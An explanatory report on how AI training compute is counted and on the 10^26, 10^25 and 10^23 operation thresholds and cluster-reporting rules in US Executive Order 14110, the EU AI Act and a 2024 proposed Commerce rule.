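# Counting training compute for AI law: the 10^26 and 10^25 thresholds in the US executive order and the EU AI Act

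## What is counted, and why lawmakers chose to count it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to identify models that need closer oversight. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and required developers of models above it to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. The Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, on those above this threshold.

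Both thresholds apply to the computation used to train a model rather than to what the model can do. The rules therefore assume that more computation generally produces a more capable model, and that a more capable model is more likely to be dangerous. Researchers dispute how far this holds. The counting is fairly simple arithmetic, though much of the later legal argument was about its details.

### Operations and speed

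Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or very small values. A FLOP count is a total, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a defence of such rules from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, illustrate the difference with the A100, an Nvidia chip for AI work. Its peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, so one A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A single chip would take about a thousand years to reach the EU threshold and ten thousand to reach the American one, which is why developers train large models on thousands of chips at once.

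The two laws differ slightly on what to count. The executive order covered "integer or floating-point operations" (Federal Register, 2023), while the AI Act mentions only floating-point operations. The difference matters little for now because most training uses floating-point arithmetic, but Heim and Koessler advised the EU to adopt the broader wording in case that changes. The order also set a threshold for computing clusters, measured in operations per second.

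### What the operations are for

The models at issue are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. The network receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and uses its parameters to guess the next token. Training software compares the guess with the token that actually came next, slightly adjusts the parameters to improve the guess, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

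Pre-training is the first long run on broad data. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14%. The share has since grown in at least some models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's in-house science service, puts post-training at about 20% of the compute budget of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

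These shares matter because the AI Act counts both stages, whereas Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is based on pre-training, and that developers fine-tune a model too many times to measure it again after each round. They acknowledge that post-training can improve a model's abilities by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Counting only pre-training misses that gain, so they would allow for it when setting the threshold.

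### Counting from the model's design

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins. The architecture-based estimate uses the number of parameters in the model and the number of tokens it will process, and it is based on the computation each parameter requires for each token.

In the forward pass, the network computes its guess by multiplying each parameter by a number from the previous layer and adding the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass then carries the error in the guess back through the layers. For each parameter, it uses one multiplication and one addition to calculate how much that parameter contributed to the error, and another multiplication and addition to pass the error to the earlier layer, which makes 4 more operations. Erben and colleagues note that when a developer freezes some parameters, so that training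 no longer changes them, each takes 4 operations per token instead of 6, because training skips only the step that calculates the parameter's own correction.

The full cost is 6 operations per parameter per token. For a model with P parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to several real models, which the annex leaves unnamed. Model A is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

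C ≈ 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

D counts every token the network processes, including repeats. The developer of Model G, which has 2.6 billion parameters, had only 61 billion tokens of data but trained the model on them 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the compute is about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, twice that of Model A.

For P, Erben and colleagues count only the parameters a model uses for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, but a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network. If a model has 100 billion parameters and uses 10 billion of them for each token, P is 10 billion.

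The formula also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which a language model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. That computation grows with the length of the passage. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compared the short formula with a detailed count and found a gap of about 6%. They advise using a fuller formula if training ever moves mainly to passages longer than 100,000 tokens.

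### Counting from the chips

The hardware-based estimate requires no knowledge of the model. It multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the time they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for the results of earlier calculations. Erben and colleagues report that it usually ranges from 20% to 60% for language models.

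Model B in the Commission's annex is an image generator with a billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 hours of A100 time. Since the formula multiplies chips by seconds, it makes no difference whether 200 chips ran for 1,000 hours or 2,000 chips for 100. The European Commission took 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s as the peak speed and assumed a utilisation of 50%:

C ≈ (200,000 × 3,600) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

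The annex rounds this to 10^23. This figure assumes 50% efficiency. At 20% it would be 4.3 × 10^22, and at 60% it would be 1.3 × 10^23, so the assumption can put a model on either side of 10^23, the line at which the Commission starts to regard a model as general-purpose. Outsiders usually have to guess the efficiency, while a developer with logs from its own chips does not.

Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit number format common in training. By the same formula, 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take a little over three months to reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold, and 3,000 would reach the 10^25 threshold in the same time.

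The number format affects H, because halving the bits in each number roughly doubles the chip's speed. An estimate has to use the peak speed for the format used in training. The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues provide some support for this approach, reporting that, at the same FLOP count, a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit numbers.

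Calculating compute from hardware records and from the model's architecture gives similar totals when all the inputs are known. Even where researchers had to guess some inputs, the results typically agreed and differed by at most a factor of two, according to earlier work cited by Erben and colleagues, so the choice between the methods is mostly practical. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware records for regulation because they cover any training technique and reveal little about the model. But these records don't show which operations each technique used, and they miss work done on somebody else's machines. The architecture formula can separate the stages of training, but it requires developers to disclose the size of the model and its dataset, which they may regard as trade secrets. Erben and colleagues would ask providers for both figures, since a wide gap between them may point to false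 reporting. The European Commission lets providers choose the method and accepts a 30% margin of error.

### The reasons for using compute

Heim and Koessler begin their case with scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm, either because someone misuses it or because it pursues aims its developer did not intend. People will also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures will do more damage.

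Each step in this argument from compute to risk holds only roughly. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and the harm a model does depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept all this and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

Compute is still a useful measure, mostly because a developer knows roughly how much a training run will take before it starts. No company commits tens of thousands of chips and many millions of dollars without a plan. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, or count its users before it is on the market. A regulator who learns the compute figure in advance can ask for precautions during training, such as protection against theft of the model.

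In principle, outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the training data or the model's design. But Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the EU AI Act gives regulators the legal authority to obtain this usage data from cloud companies.

Compute is also hard to game. A developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark to stay under a limit and lose little, but one that cuts compute without changing its methods gets a weaker model. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Heim and Koessler class this as ordinary progress rather than evasion, which is fair as to motive, but either way more capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

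The last reason is that training at this scale is expensive, so the thresholds spare universities and small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chip time costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. These estimates are low because they assume a rent of $1.80 an hour for an H100 and leave out staff and the experiments that precede the final run. At 40% utilisation, the same hourly rent brings the chip time for 10^26 to about $125 million. But the amount of computation a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years, so smaller firms are slowly becoming able to afford training runs that reach a fixed threshold.

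Erben and colleagues give much the same reasons in their study for the Commission, but the study is not independent support for the first paper, because Lennart Heim is an author of both.

### A filter that comes before the judgement

Compute is a crude measure, but it can be useful if little depends on it. Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a compute threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige its developer to test it and assess the risks. They say the test results should determine which safety measures the developer has to keep, and that the developer should be free to drop its initial precautions if the model turns out to be harmless.

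Other fields of law use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level, and carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their risks, though having that many users is not proof of harm.

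Executive Order 14110 fitted this pattern closely, since it demanded information from developers above 10^26. The AI Act requires more, including measures to reduce risk and adequate cybersecurity. But passing 10^25 creates only a rebuttable presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider, meaning the company or person responsible for placing the model on the EU market, may argue that it does not. Recital 111 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for an "initial threshold" supplemented by capability benchmarks. The Commission can also decide on its own to classify a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk. Much of AI law needs no compute threshold. Biased hiring software or a breach of copyright can involve a small model as easily as a large one, so Heim and Koessler would not use compute thresholds in the rules on those matters.

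The European Commission also uses compute to judge whether a model is general-purpose at all. Recital 98 of the Act refers to models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so the Commission could replace two limits with one. It first proposed 10^22 FLOP and raised this to 10^23 after a public consultation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission explained that several of its original examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, which it considered unrepresentative of the models that the Act should cover.

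In the annex's examples, the new threshold of 10^23 FLOP fits the recital only loosely. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters but took less than 10^23 FLOP to train. Model C, with only 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. The European Commission therefore treats 10^23 as an indication that a model is general-purpose and allows exceptions both ways. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold can still qualify.

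### The thresholds in law

The federal American thresholds lapsed with the executive order, although some states later wrote 10^26 into their laws. Both EU numbers remain. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still lists 10^25 after that year's amendments to the Act, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gives 10^23 as the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) described this change as the end of the grace period.

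| Threshold | Law | Status in December 2026 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | US Executive Order 14110 | Not in force since January 2025; some state laws use the same number | Developer reports training plans, security measures and safety-test results to the federal government |
| 10^23 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | US Executive Order 14110 | Not in force since January 2025 | The same reports |
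| 10^20 operations per second, for a computing cluster in one data centre | US Executive Order 14110 | Not in force since January 2025 | Owner or developer reports the cluster's existence, location and total computing power |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Presumption of systemic risk: provider notifies the Commission, evaluates the model, reduces risks, reports serious incidents and secures the model |
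| 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates text, speech, images or video | Commission guidelines on the EU AI Act (not binding) | In use since July 2025 | Indication that the model is general-purpose: provider keeps technical documentation, adopts a copyright policy and publishes a summary of the training data |

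## Executive Order 14110: 10^26 operations, and 10^23 for biological data

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or had shown an intention to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, learns from broad data and is useful in a wide range of contexts (quoted in CNAS 2023). The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

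The last part of that definition requires judging how dangerous a model is, which experts did not know how to do in 2023, as Paul Scharre of CNAS told Time magazine. The order therefore left the Secretary of Commerce to set the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the Federal Register text. For a model trained on "primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23.

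Both numbers were meant to be temporary. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not completed it when the order lapsed, so the numbers were never replaced.

Section 4.2 did not specify which stages of training to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, notes that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training, and post-training makes up 20% of the total. The total is then about 1.1 × 10^26, so the model exceeds the 10^26 threshold only if post-training is counted.

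### What companies had to report

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how it guarded them against theft.

The company also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for these tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report any tests they had run for certain dangers, including whether the model made biological weapons easier to obtain, whether it could find and exploit software flaws, and whether it could copy itself. This interim clause did not require companies to run new tests.

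The order set no pass mark and did not specify what would happen if a company reported a dangerous model. *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), an article in Time, quoted experts who disagreed about the consequences. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, called them "totally unclear". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block such a model or even order its deletion. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the reports would let the department judge whether a company's precautions were enough, but section 4.2 gave it no standard for that judgement.

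Section 4.2 used the 10^26 figure again in a provision about cloud companies. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Until the department set its own test, a model met that description if training it took more than 10^26 operations on a cluster above the order's hardware threshold. Blue and Shankar (2024), in *Cloud Wars*, objected that computing power was an arbitrary sign of malicious activity, and that the rule ignored ways of getting computing power other than the cloud. Their objection is stronger here than against the main reporting duty, because a large training run is some evidence that a model will be capable but hardly evidence of what a customer intends to do with it.

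### The legal basis

*The AI Executive Order*, a client briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that a president can impose duties on private companies by executive order only if the Constitution or an act of Congress grants the power to do so. For the reporting duty, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The order's wording follows the Act's purpose, as the reports were to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defence.

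Morrison Foerster left open whether forced disclosure about AI models fell within those powers. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the US Air Force, told Henshall that this use of the Act was "very aggressive" and open to challenge. He doubted that anyone would sue, because nearly all the affected companies were already working with the government voluntarily. He thought the government's legal position would be weaker if it went beyond disclosure and acted against a developer. Hammond disagreed, pointing out that the government had recently used the Act to force companies to make things against their will, and arguing that it could also use it to force them to stop.

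The cloud rules relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and on a national emergency over cyberattacks that a 2015 executive order had declared. A successful challenge to the reporting duty would therefore not have automatically invalidated the cloud rules.

### Where 10^26 came from

Section 4.2 does not explain either number. The number 10^26 had appeared almost four months earlier in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose authors included academics, think-tank researchers and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety rules for the most capable models and discussed in an appendix how a law might define them.

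Nobody could reliably tell in advance whether a planned model would have dangerous abilities. One simple option, they wrote, was to cover any foundation model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 FLOP. They listed this among several options and said they had no definite recommendation. They later used the same number to define an exemption. No broadly capable model yet seemed dangerous enough to need the rules, so a law could exempt everything below, "say", 10^26, and academic and other small developers would know that it did not apply to them. They estimated in a footnote that this much compute would cost close to $100 million or more.

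Anderljung and colleagues did not derive 10^26 from any measurement of danger. Because better algorithms make any fixed threshold less effective, they considered one that falls over time by a formula, much as some dollar amounts in American law rise with inflation. A developer could also release a model trained just below the threshold, and someone else could then train it past the threshold. To address this, they suggested light requirements on openly releasing models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold amount.

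A second proposal came out in the same month as the order. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted cloud companies to check the identity of customers who bought very large amounts of computation, as banks do with theirs. The order's cloud provisions resemble this scheme but set a higher threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the training compute of models already in use, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. For GPT-4, that was around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the order's threshold.

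The closest thing to an official explanation comes from Scharre, who attended a White House briefing on the order. Scharre told Henshall that, according to an administration official, the threshold was meant to exclude current models but probably cover the next generation of leading ones. This is a second-hand account of an unnamed official, though Henshall published it in Time only two days after the signing. Morrison Foerster's briefing repeats the statement from Time, so it isn't independent confirmation.

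Estimates from the time fit that aim. Henshall cites the research group Epoch AI, which put the training compute of GPT-4, then the most capable public model, at a fifth of the threshold. Understanding AI's *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained* used a similar figure, which it attributed to rumour. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, had taken 3.14 × 10^23 operations, about 1/318 of the threshold. Epoch AI also found that the compute used to train AI models was doubling about every six months. At that rate, training compute would grow fivefold from GPT-4's level, and so reach the threshold, in about 14 months.

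The matching number is weak evidence that the White House took its threshold from Anderljung and colleagues' July paper. Drafters who had never seen the paper could easily have chosen 10^26 if they wanted a power of ten just above GPT-4's compute, because 10^25 would have covered GPT-4 and 10^27 was 50 times its compute, nearly three years away at the same rate of growth. Understanding AI called the threshold "arbitrary", which is fair if the question is how much computation makes a model dangerous, but it was a reasonable way to separate existing models from the next ones.

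It is also uncertain who wrote the number into the order. In September 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published a letter from Senator Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, to the head of RAND, a policy research institute. Citing reporting by Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts for the order and had been especially involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz's letter is hostile, accusing the administration of planning to censor speech, and he does not say in it who chose 10^26. RAND's involvement in the drafting is well attested, but it is only a guess that its staff proposed the number.

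The July paper and the official's account also imply that the threshold should move in different directions. A threshold meant to catch models above a certain level of danger should fall as algorithms improve, as Anderljung and colleagues expected, while one meant to catch only the newest models should rise as companies build bigger ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on international AI institutions, describes 10^26 as a standard that is meant to rise. The order told the Commerce Department to keep the conditions up to date but did not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

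### The lower line for biological data

Biological sequence data are strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA, RNA or proteins. A neural network can learn patterns in them much as it learns patterns in text. Such a model may help design a medicine, but the worry is that it may also help design a pathogen or toxin.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the threshold for biological data is lower because specialised models can be dangerous with far less training than general models need. AlphaFold, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, took very little compute to train compared with the leading language models, so a threshold of 10^26 would not cover models of this type.

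Even the 10^23 threshold misses some of the cases that prompted concern. Both that article and Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment with MegaSyn, a drug-design program. Researchers made it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, and in under six hours it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But MegaSyn designs chemical compounds and does not work on genetic or protein sequences, so the 10^23 threshold would probably not have applied to it at any amount of compute. The article also concedes that in some fields a dangerous model may need so little computation that no compute threshold is practical.

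Section 4.2 did not give a percentage for "primarily" or specify whether to measure the share by the number of tokens, by the operations used on them or in some other way. It also did not address models trained on both protein sequences and written descriptions of what the proteins do. On the natural reading, the biological data had to be the main part of the training data, while the compute figure covered the whole run. A general model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of them on biological sequences, would have used 10^24 operations on biology, ten times the lower threshold. Yet neither threshold would have covered it, because most of its data were not biological and its total was below 10^26. A model trained only on sequences would have been covered just above 10^23.

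The 10^23 threshold also fitted badly with the order's own definition. The reporting requirement covered dual-use foundation models, which the order defined as having at least tens of billions of parameters and working in a wide range of contexts. Morrison Foerster suggested that the drafters probably assumed any model above either threshold would meet this definition. That assumption is plausible for 10^26 but not for 10^23, because by the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a model with 5 billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after about 3.3 trillion tokens. A protein model of that size would be too small for the definition, and perhaps too specialised as well, so its developer could have argued that there was nothing to report.

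The lower threshold for biological data meant that university laboratories might have to report. At the chip price that Heim and Koessler assume, 10^23 operations cost about $70,000, which such a laboratory can afford. GPT-3 had used three times as much compute in 2020, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* counts more than 200 models of all kinds above 10^23, up from two in 2017. The argument that compute thresholds spare academic researchers therefore holds for 10^26 but not for 10^23, and only the restriction to biological sequence data kept the number of affected developers small.

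### Revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later, he issued an order setting out a new AI policy. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy (Federal Register, 2025). The review included the Commerce Department's unfinished rules.

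By then the next generation of models was due, and the first above 10^26 operations would have arrived in about May 2024, fourteen months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Yet *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which covers the revocation, still describes 10^26 as more compute than any known model had used. Developers keep many compute figures secret, so a model may have crossed the threshold without public knowledge. The duty also covered planned training, so a company could have owed the government a report well before it finished a model of that size.

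Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a category of "covered frontier models", without a compute threshold, for a voluntary system of national-security oversight. Officials decide which models belong in the category through a classified process that tests their ability to carry out advanced cyber operations (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). The process measures an ability directly, which the 2023 order could not do. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that, because the criteria are secret, developers may not know beforehand whether a model qualifies. Under the Biden order, they could work that out from their training plans.

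## The computing-cluster test: 10^20 operations per second and fast networking

Executive Order 14110 also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters, which are groups of machines linked to work on one job. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power to the government. This duty covered individuals and organisations of every kind, whether or not they trained models, while the duty to report models applied only to companies.

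Under the interim definition in the Federal Register, a computing cluster had to be reported only if it met three conditions. Its machines had to be "physically co-located in a single datacenter" and "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). They also needed a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI".

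### What each condition leaves out

The networking condition separates clusters suited to training from ordinary collections of servers. During training, the chips divide the work and exchange results after each step, and slow links leave them idle. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one full set of corrections to the model's weights, at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes. Sending it would take about 11 seconds over a single 100 Gbit/s link and nearly two minutes over a 10 Gbit/s link. Real training software splits these transfers among many links, but there is so much traffic that developers still pay for fast networks. A company that uses thousands of servers to deliver web pages needs such networks much less.

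"Transitively" means machines can be connected through other machines. If A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even though A and C have no direct link. Without that word, an owner could have described one large network as many small clusters, because no machine in a cluster of thousands has a cable to every other. The order did not specify whether the 100 Gbit/s applied to each chip or to each server. A server with eight chips and 50 Gbit/s for each has 400 Gbit/s in total, so it would exceed the threshold if bandwidth were counted per server but not if it were counted per chip.

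The third condition uses peak speed, which an owner can calculate from the number and type of chips. But "for training AI" could refer to what the machines can do or to what the owner uses them for. A weather-forecasting supercomputer built from the same chips as an AI cluster would meet the condition only under the first reading.

### Why the order measured speed as well as total operations

The 10^26 threshold applies only to someone who has trained a large model or plans to. A cluster exists before anyone decides what to train on it, and its owner is often a cloud company that rents it to others. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), a response to the separate rule on foreign cloud customers, objected that cloud providers do not readily have access to information about customers' AI training practices. Providers know what hardware they own, so they can apply a speed test even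 when they cannot count the operations in a customer's training run.

The hardware test was also broader because, as Heim and Koessler point out, it applied to merely possessing machines, which can run finished models as well as train new ones. If the test is read as depending on a cluster's capability, a data centre used only to answer users' questions would still have had to be reported.

### How long a cluster at the threshold would take

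At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The time it needs for 10^26 operations is

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

At the usual utilisation of 20% to 60%, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 operations per second would take about 58 to 19 days to perform 10^26 operations. At 40%, it would reach the order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, in about 42 minutes.

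In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, a submission from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, Chaudhry (2024) used similar arithmetic to question the threshold. A cluster running at a full peak speed of 10^20 operations per second would perform 10^26 operations in about 11 days and 10^23 in 1,000 seconds. Chaudhry suggested that 10^19 might be a better threshold because, to the nearest power of ten, it is the speed needed to train a model with 10^26 operations in three months.

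That calculation assumes that the chips always run at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a peak speed of 10^19 operations per second would need more than nine months to reach 10^26 operations, and finishing within a quarter would take a peak speed of about 3.2 × 10^19. The threshold of 10^20 is still about three times too high by that standard. A cluster of 30,000 H100s could train a model past 10^26 in a little over three months, yet its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is less than a third of the hardware threshold. The developer would have had to report the model, but the cluster's owner would not have had to report the cluster.

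This gap mattered more for foreign customers of American cloud companies, because the interim test for them required both the 10^26 threshold and the hardware definition to be met. A foreign customer could therefore have trained a model of any size on a cluster with half the threshold speed without the cloud company having to report it. At 40% utilisation, that cluster would have taken 58 days to reach 10^26 operations, compared with 29 days for one at the threshold speed.

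### Peak speed depends on the number format

Because halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, the number of chips at the threshold depends on the number format.

| Chip and number format | Approximate peak speed of one chip | Chips needed for 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 3.12 × 10^14 | 320,000 |
| H100, 16-bit | 10^15 | 100,000 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 50,000 |

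An owner of 75,000 H100s would be below the threshold in 16-bit arithmetic and well above it in 8-bit. The range is wider for newer chips that also support 4-bit arithmetic, because reaching the threshold would take about a quarter as many chips in 4-bit as in 16-bit.

The order did not name a number format. Read literally, a "theoretical maximum" is the chip's speed in its fastest format. The words "for training AI" may limit this to formats that developers use for training. In that case, a cluster could cross the threshold without any change to its hardware once developers learned to train with fewer bits. The order also counts integer operations, which adds to the uncertainty because a chip may be fastest at integer operations even if nobody trains with them.

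The choice of format also affects how long a cluster at the threshold takes to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster that reaches 10^20 operations per second only in 4-bit arithmetic runs at about a quarter of that speed in 16-bit. Training in 16-bit at 40% utilisation, it would take almost four months to reach that total.

A count of total operations largely avoids this difficulty. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, which works for a training run because the developer has already chosen the number formats. But when an owner first reports a cluster, there is no past run to show which formats to count. The order could have specified 16-bit arithmetic, or multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in an operation, which would give an H100 about the same score at 16-bit and 8-bit precision.

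### Training across several data centres

Suppose a company had 40,000 H100s in each of three data centres. In 16-bit arithmetic, each site would have a peak of 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the three together would have 1.2 × 10^20. Even if the company joined the sites with links faster than 100 Gbit/s and trained one model on all of them, it would have had no cluster to report, because the machines were not in a single data centre. The order did not specify whether neighbouring buildings on one campus counted as a single data centre.

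Data take longer to travel between sites than within one, so a developer that splits the work may have to arrange the training so that the sites exchange results less often. It would be unlikely to split the work only to avoid a short report, but it might do so for other reasons, such as a shortage of electricity at any one site.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distributed training among the main threats to rules based on computing power. Developers seldom disclose where they train their models, so it is hard to tell how common the practice is. It is difficult for regulators to detect because a customer can divide a large job among several cloud companies, and each company's billing records cover only its own machines. Ansari also reports that software trained to recognise AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals identified it with 95%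 accuracy across ten model designs. But its accuracy falls when the training is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

The 10^26 threshold for models had no location condition, so an American company that trained a model across several sites still had to report it. The requirement that a cluster be in a single data centre left gaps in hardware reporting and in the provision on foreign customers. Under that provision, a training run spread over several data centres would not have met the cluster requirement, which was the second half of the test.

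### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Commerce Department assigned its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls, to replace the interim definitions. According to the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the proposed rule targeted the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers.

The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It kept the figure of 10^20 operations per second but changed the definition around it:

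| | Executive Order 14110 | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Machines in a single data centre | No such condition |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Theoretical maximum for AI training | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Counting a multiplication followed by an addition | Not specified | Two operations |
| Number format | Not specified | Not specified |

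Sparsity here means a shortcut that lets some chips skip multiplications by zero. Manufacturers often advertise the speed with sparsity, which can be double the ordinary speed. The proposal required owners to use the ordinary speed. It also told them to count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, which removed another possible factor of two. But the Bureau didn't specify the number format, which could change the number of H100s needed to reach the threshold from 100,000 to 50,000.

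Dropping the single-data-centre condition could have brought training across sites within the definition, but the machines still had to be connected by "data center networking", which might exclude links between data centres. The higher networking figure narrowed the definition, since a cluster with 200 Gbit/s links met the order's version but would not have met the new one. The Bureau explained neither change, though it may have raised the networking figure to exclude older or general-purpose clusters as fast networks became more common.

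The reasons the Bureau did give concerned defence. Makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI, and the Bureau wanted to know how many American companies were developing powerful models or had the hardware to do so. It would use the answers to judge whether the government needed to encourage development, and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defence work.

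Anyone covered by the rule would report quarterly, sending an email by the 15th of January, April, July or October that listed any above-threshold training run or new cluster planned for the following six months. The Bureau would then send questions, with 30 days for a reply, and could ask for clarification within seven days. Someone with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before the duty lapsed. The rule applied to American citizens, residents and organisations, including foreign branches.

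These questions had to cover a list of topics, mainly models' training, weights, safety tests and other risks. The list did not include a cluster's location and total computing power, which the order had required owners to report. The Bureau could ask about other things, but a cloud company with no models of its own might have received a questionnaire that mostly did not apply to it.

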